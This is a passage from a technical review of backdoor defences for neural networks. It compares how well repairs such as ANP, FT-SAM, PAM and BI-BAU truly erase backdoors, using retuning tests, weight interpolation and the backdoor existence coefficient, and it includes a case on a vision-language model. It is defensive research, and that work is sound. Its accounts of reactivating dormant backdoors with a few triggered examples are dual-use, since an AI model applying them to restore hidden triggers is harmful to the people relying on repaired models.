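FT-SAM's low attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 is the best-supported result, since the NTT researchers and Karim and colleagues also found it. Its resistance to new attacks is less certain, because the method failed on the Blended backdoor that Wei and colleagues had trained to have a flat minimum.

The NTT tests did not reproduce TSBD's low ASR, but they replaced half of the method and probably included at least one failed implementation. They are stronger evidence that TSBD is hard to transfer to new networks than that its original results were wrong.

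None of these evaluations includes GN-FT. The NTT team's attempt to use TSBD's second stage is the closest, since that stage uses the same penalty as GN-FT. But the team worked with image classifiers instead of speech networks, and started from networks with erased weights. An independent test of GN-FT would need to start from speech networks with their weights intact and compare the penalty with ordinary fine-tuning at several learning rates.

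## Tests of whether a repaired model still holds the backdoor

The evaluations so far judged repairs mainly by ASR, which measures only a network's outputs. A network can stop giving the attacker's label and still keep most of the weights that recognise the trigger. In the NTT researchers' tests, for example, pruning brought the ASR of a BadNets backdoor close to zero, but fine-tuning on clean images alone then restored the backdoor.

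### Suppressed and erased backdoors

Suppose one neuron fires only when the trigger is present and adds 10 points to the score of the attacker's class. If the correct class normally leads by 5 points, the model will predict the attacker's class whenever the trigger is present. A repair could weaken the neuron's connection to the attacker's class until it adds only 3 points, which would bring ASR to zero. But the neuron would still detect the trigger just as reliably, and strengthening that one connection would restore the backdoor for every image.

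A repaired model may still have a neuron that detects the trigger, with only a weakened connection to the attacker's label. A few triggered examples may be enough to strengthen that connection. Its weight gets no gradient on clean images, because the neuron is inactive, but it gets a large one on a triggered image that carries the attacker's label. A network that never had the backdoor has no such neuron, so it must first learn to detect the trigger.

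### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues use this difference to test repairs in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They train a repaired CIFAR-10 network for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which have the trigger and the attacker's label. They then compare its attack success rate with that of a never-backdoored network given the same extra training.

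The test uses one triggered image for Blended, two for LC (a label-consistent attack, which leaves every training label correct), five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. With more, the clean network would learn the backdoor too, and the comparison would no longer show whether the repaired model had kept it. Ten BadNets images, for example, would significantly raise the clean network's ASR.

For a second comparison, Min and colleagues used the true trigger to repair networks. They added it to 10% of the defender's images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned for 20 epochs. No real defender could do this, but it shows what a repair can achieve with full knowledge of the attack.

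The table gives the ASR, in percent, after repair and after retuning for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. BTI is a defence that reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
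| Repaired with the true trigger | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |

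All five practical repairs left an attack success rate (ASR) below 6%, which would count as a success in an ordinary benchmark. After retuning, their average ASR ranged from 84% for ANP to 98% for I-BAU, compared with 2.7% for the never-backdoored network. Across the wider set of experiments, Min and colleagues reported an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. The group includes FST's developers, who had no reason to make it look bad.

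Some repairs did better in other settings. After repair with FT-SAM, retuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) of LC to only 17.96% on a ResNet-50 and 12.23% on a DenseNet-161. At a 1% poisoning rate, the Blended network repaired with ANP had an ASR of 0.82% after retuning, lower than the clean network's 2.77%.

FT-SAM may also have been at a disadvantage, because Min and colleagues set its permitted shift to 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on Tiny ImageNet, while its developers used 2 and 8. A larger shift might have changed the backdoor neurons more, but the effect would have to be very large to close a gap of more than 80 points.

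### What the two comparisons establish

The network repaired with the true trigger had also been fine-tuned, yet it resisted poisoning. This helps rule out one alternative explanation, that any fine-tuned network is easy to poison.

The network trained on triggered images with correct labels is a less convincing example of an erased backdoor, because this training teaches it to resist that particular trigger, and retuning then has to overcome the resistance. On Blended and LC, its ASR after retuning was even lower than that of the never-backdoored network. Part of the trigger detector could remain, with its effect on the output reversed. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that language models still recognised a trigger after learning not to act on it.

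Retuning each repaired network with a new trigger would be a useful further control. If the network learned the new trigger as quickly as the old one, the repair would have made it easier to poison in general. If it learned only the old trigger quickly, the likely cause would be a remnant of the original backdoor.

The test is more useful as a measurement than as a model of a real attack, because an attacker would need to change the repaired network's weights. Min and colleagues acknowledge that this is often impractical. It could still happen if the owner kept training the network on data collected from the internet that included a few triggered images.

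### Interpolating between backdoored and repaired weights

To find out why the true trigger worked so much better, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored network it came from:

W_t = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

Researchers mixed the backdoored weights W₀ with the repaired weights W₁ using the formula (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁, where t = 0 gives the backdoored network and t = 1 the repaired one. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) of the mixtures between the two.

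As backdoored weights are mixed into a repaired network, ASR must eventually rise, and the useful result is the proportion at which it does. With most repairs, ASR was above 20% by the time backdoored weights made up half of the mixture. With the true-trigger repair, it was still at most 2% at that point and stayed low until backdoored weights made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too soon, at weights where ASR is low but which are still close to the backdoored ones. A short period of retuning can then bring the backdoor back.

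Clean accuracy hardly changed along these lines in weight space, so a defender who measures only clean accuracy cannot tell whether the repaired weights are close to the backdoored model's or far from them. Wei and colleagues found much the same in their D3 experiments. Like D3, FST moves the final layer away from its original weights, but it failed the retuning test. This suggests that moving the final layer is not enough, probably because retuning can reconnect it to a trigger detector in the earlier layers.

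The distance between the repaired and backdoored models' weights cannot fully explain how quickly retuning restores the backdoor. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reorders a network's neurons as part of its repair. Reordering alone can move the weights a long way without changing any output. Training also proceeds in the same way afterwards, so retuning would restore the backdoor just as fast. Whether a short period of training can restore the backdoor matters more than distance, which is only a rough guide to it.

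### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to push a repair further along this line. Each step shifts the current weights W a distance ρ back towards the backdoored weights W₀, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the unshifted weights:

W̃ = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

W ← W − η∇L(W̃)

The loss L covers clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. PAM has the same two-point structure as SAM, but it shifts the weights towards the attacker's version rather than in the direction that raises the loss.

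For example, suppose one weight is 0 in the backdoored network and the backdoor works whenever that weight is below 1.6. Ordinary training on triggered images barely moves the weight once it passes 1.6. With ρ = 0.5, PAM computes the gradient at a point 0.5 closer to zero, so it keeps increasing the weight until it reaches 2.1. Retuning then has to move the weight back by 0.5 before the backdoor works again.

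The formula needs a small correction at the start of training, when W equals W₀ and W₀ − W is zero, so it has no direction. Until the weights have moved a distance of ρ, the shifted point also lies beyond W₀ rather than between the two networks.

The table shows PAM's average percentages over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets. The last column shows the attack success rate (ASR) for a network that was never backdoored, after the same retuning.

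| Setting | Accuracy before → after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | Clean network after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 94.57 → 92.68 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% poisoned | 92.03 → 92.25 | 1.41 | 3.73 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% poisoned | 94.14 → 92.38 | 1.23 | 4.97 | 3.79 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 78.83 → 75.56 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
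| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 73.10 → 68.23 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 1.36 |

On the CIFAR datasets, networks repaired with PAM resisted retuning almost as well as a clean network. They resisted it less well on Tiny ImageNet, where ASR after retuning was 7.48%, accuracy fell by almost five points, and ASR for the SSBA backdoor returned to 14.26%. Min and colleagues nevertheless write that average ASR after retuning was below 4.5% on all three datasets and that accuracy fell by only around 2%.

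PAM depends on BTI to reconstruct the trigger, but BTI alone does not explain PAM's success. Networks repaired with only BTI had an average ASR of 92% after retuning, and those repaired with BTI and SAM averaged 97%. PAM's success therefore seems to come from its shift towards the backdoored weights.

The choice of ρ is a practical difficulty. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC, but a defender would not know which attack to prepare for. They also varied ρ on the Blended network:

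| ρ | Accuracy after repair (%) | ASR after repair (%) | ASR after retuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a limit such as 92%. A defender who took the largest value that meets this limit would pick 0.7 here, which works well. This rule avoids the mistake of maximising clean accuracy, which would lead to 0.1, but the defender still has to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up.

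### A retest with harder attacks

An outside test of PAM gave much worse results. It comes from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a different group from the developers of FT-SAM. They retuned repaired CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s with ten backdoors, several of which make the features of triggered and clean images hard to separate. These are the averages, including those for their own method, BI-BAU:

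| Repair | Accuracy (%) | ASR after repair (%) | ASR after retuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – |
| True trigger | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| BTI | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues blame PAM's failures on BTI, which reconstructs triggers poorly when clean and backdoor features overlap. This explanation fits the results for SIG, Narcissus and Refool (which uses reflections as triggers), where ASR returned to between 70% and 83%, but not the result for BadNets, whose simple patch should be easy to reconstruct. ASR on PAM's BadNets network rose from 0% to 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in the tests by PAM's developers.

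Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues may have used harsher retuning than Min and colleagues. They describe adding clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, which would be only ten images alongside the triggered ones. Min and colleagues used 2%, so 0.02% could be a misprint. If it is correct, triggered images made up a far larger share of the retuning data, and the two sets of results are not comparable.

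Even the true-trigger repair failed on Refool, where ASR rose from 2.60% to 70.80%. Either knowing the trigger was not enough to erase this backdoor, or any network can learn reflections from just two examples. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues state that clean networks strongly resist retuning, but their main comparison does not list a clean network for each attack, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

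BI-BAU searches for small image changes that make the original network choose the attacker's class while the picture keeps its real content. It then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. It also adds this term to the loss:

1 / [1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀF_u(θ_b − θ)]

Here θ_b is the vector of backdoored weights, and F_u is the Fisher information matrix computed on the changed images. The term shrinks as the weights move away from θ_b, and it shrinks faster for weights that matter more for those images. BI-BAU thus pushes the weights away from the attacker's in the directions that seem to carry the backdoor. A second term, similar to the regulariser in NGF and FIP, limits changes to weights that matter for clean images.

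An ablation on four attacks shows that an ordinary attack success rate (ASR) can reveal little about whether a repaired model still holds the backdoor. Plain adversarial training, without BI-BAU's extra terms, left an average ASR of 5.32%, and adding only the terms aimed at the backdoor lowered it to 3.00%. After retuning, the average was 65.67% without those terms and 6.82% with them.

BI-BAU's resistance came with a six-point drop in average accuracy in the main test. On a vision transformer, the same version lowered accuracy by eight points, and the BadNets backdoor's ASR still returned to 54.98% after retuning. When the attacker merged the features of triggered images with those of the target class, ASR stayed low but accuracy fell from 92.36% to 74.75%. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues accept that an extreme version of this attack could defeat the method.

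### The backdoor existence coefficient

Another approach is to look for the backdoor in a repaired network's activations, without retraining. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) introduced the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) for this purpose. It requires the trigger, the original backdoored network and a clean network, so only a researcher can compute it.

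1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons with the highest TAC.
2. Pass triggered images through the backdoored, repaired and clean networks, and record the outputs of the neurons in those positions.
3. Measure how similar the repaired network's outputs are to the backdoored network's (S_DA), and do the same for the clean network (S_CA).
4. Average the following ratio over the layers:

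BEC = (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

S_AA is the similarity of the backdoored network to itself, which is 1. The backdoored network therefore has a BEC of 1 and the clean network has a BEC of 0. If a layer has an S_DA of 0.8 and an S_CA of 0.4, its ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

Zhu, Liang and Wu found that repaired networks often had a high BEC even when their ASR was close to zero. The BEC was especially high for FST, probably because FST replaces the final layer but leaves much of the earlier layers' response to the trigger in place. FT-SAM, SAU and I-BAU had lower values, but they still concluded that the backdoors were dormant rather than removed. Mingli Zhu and Baoyuan Wu also developed FT-SAM, so this conclusion applies to their own method.

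A repaired network can have a high BEC even if the repair completely removed the backdoor. Its training starts from the backdoored network's weights, so the two networks would probably have similar activations anyway. The clean network is trained separately, so neurons in matching positions may have unrelated functions. Computing the BEC of a network repaired with the true trigger would indicate how much of the similarity comes from the shared starting weights.

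The BEC also disagrees with the retuning test. FT-SAM's was relatively low, but its backdoors returned quickly in the tests by Min and colleagues. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues report both measures for BadNets, though possibly from separate runs of each repair:

| Repair | Transformed BEC | ASR after retuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.62 | 3.60 |
| SAU | 0.17 | 96.90 |
| BTI | 0.16 | 88.60 |
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 3.60 |

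ANP has by far the highest coefficient here but resists retuning as well as BI-BAU does. SAU and BTI have almost the same coefficient as BI-BAU, but their backdoors came back after retuning. ANP's good result conflicts with that of Min and colleagues, whose ANP network returned to an ASR of 100% on BadNets, so retuning results can also vary greatly between studies.

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues say they applied a sigmoid function to keep the coefficient between 0 and 1, so the values in this table are not on the original scale. A plain sigmoid would turn 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.73, but their published values range from 0.01 to 0.85. They probably rescaled the coefficient in another way too, so only the order of the methods is informative.

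Zhu, Liang and Wu and, separately, Min and colleagues have also reactivated backdoors in repaired networks through inputs alone.

### Newer defences

Some newer repairs are designed to resist retuning. *Backdoor Defense via Boundary Reconstruction* (2025) attributes the return of backdoors partly to shortcuts that remain after a repair. Its method, BDBR, adds an extra "shadow" class, trains the network to assign poisoned images to it, and then prunes that class. The paper reports particularly strong resistance to attempts to plant a similar backdoor again. Removing an output class does not by itself remove the neurons that detect the trigger, so measurements in the earlier layers would usefully complement this result.

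*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies a retuning test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The paper's method, OrthoPurify, removes the directions in the weights that it links to the backdoor. The researchers trained the repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while OrthoPurify's ASR rose much more slowly. The paper concludes that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. Showing this would require a comparison with a model that never had a backdoor, but the paper compares only an undefended model and the three repaired ones.

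### TSBD and GN-FT

No one appears to have published a retuning test or a BEC for TSBD or GN-FT. Lin and colleagues meant the gradient-norm penalty to stop the backdoor from returning during TSBD's second stage, but that stage uses only clean images. A little of the backdoor apparently still returned in their ablation, which suggests that the reset had not completely erased it.

The closest evidence on GN-FT is FT-SAM's failure, since both methods fine-tune on clean data alone, using gradients from slightly shifted weights. The closest evidence on TSBD is the mixed results of ANP, which also disables suspect neurons. TSBD may do better because it sets about a tenth of the weights to zero and moves the network further from the attacker's version. It could do worse if the other 30% of the weights in the selected neurons still respond to the trigger.

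Testing GN-FT would mean adapting the retuning test to speech. The researcher would first have to find how many triggered recordings a never-backdoored speech network can be trained on without learning the trigger, and then train the repaired network on no more than that number. The result would help interpret Zhou and colleagues' plots, which show fewer backdoored neurons after GN-FT. If the backdoor came back after training on a few recordings, many of the neurons they reclassified as redundant were probably still detecting the trigger.
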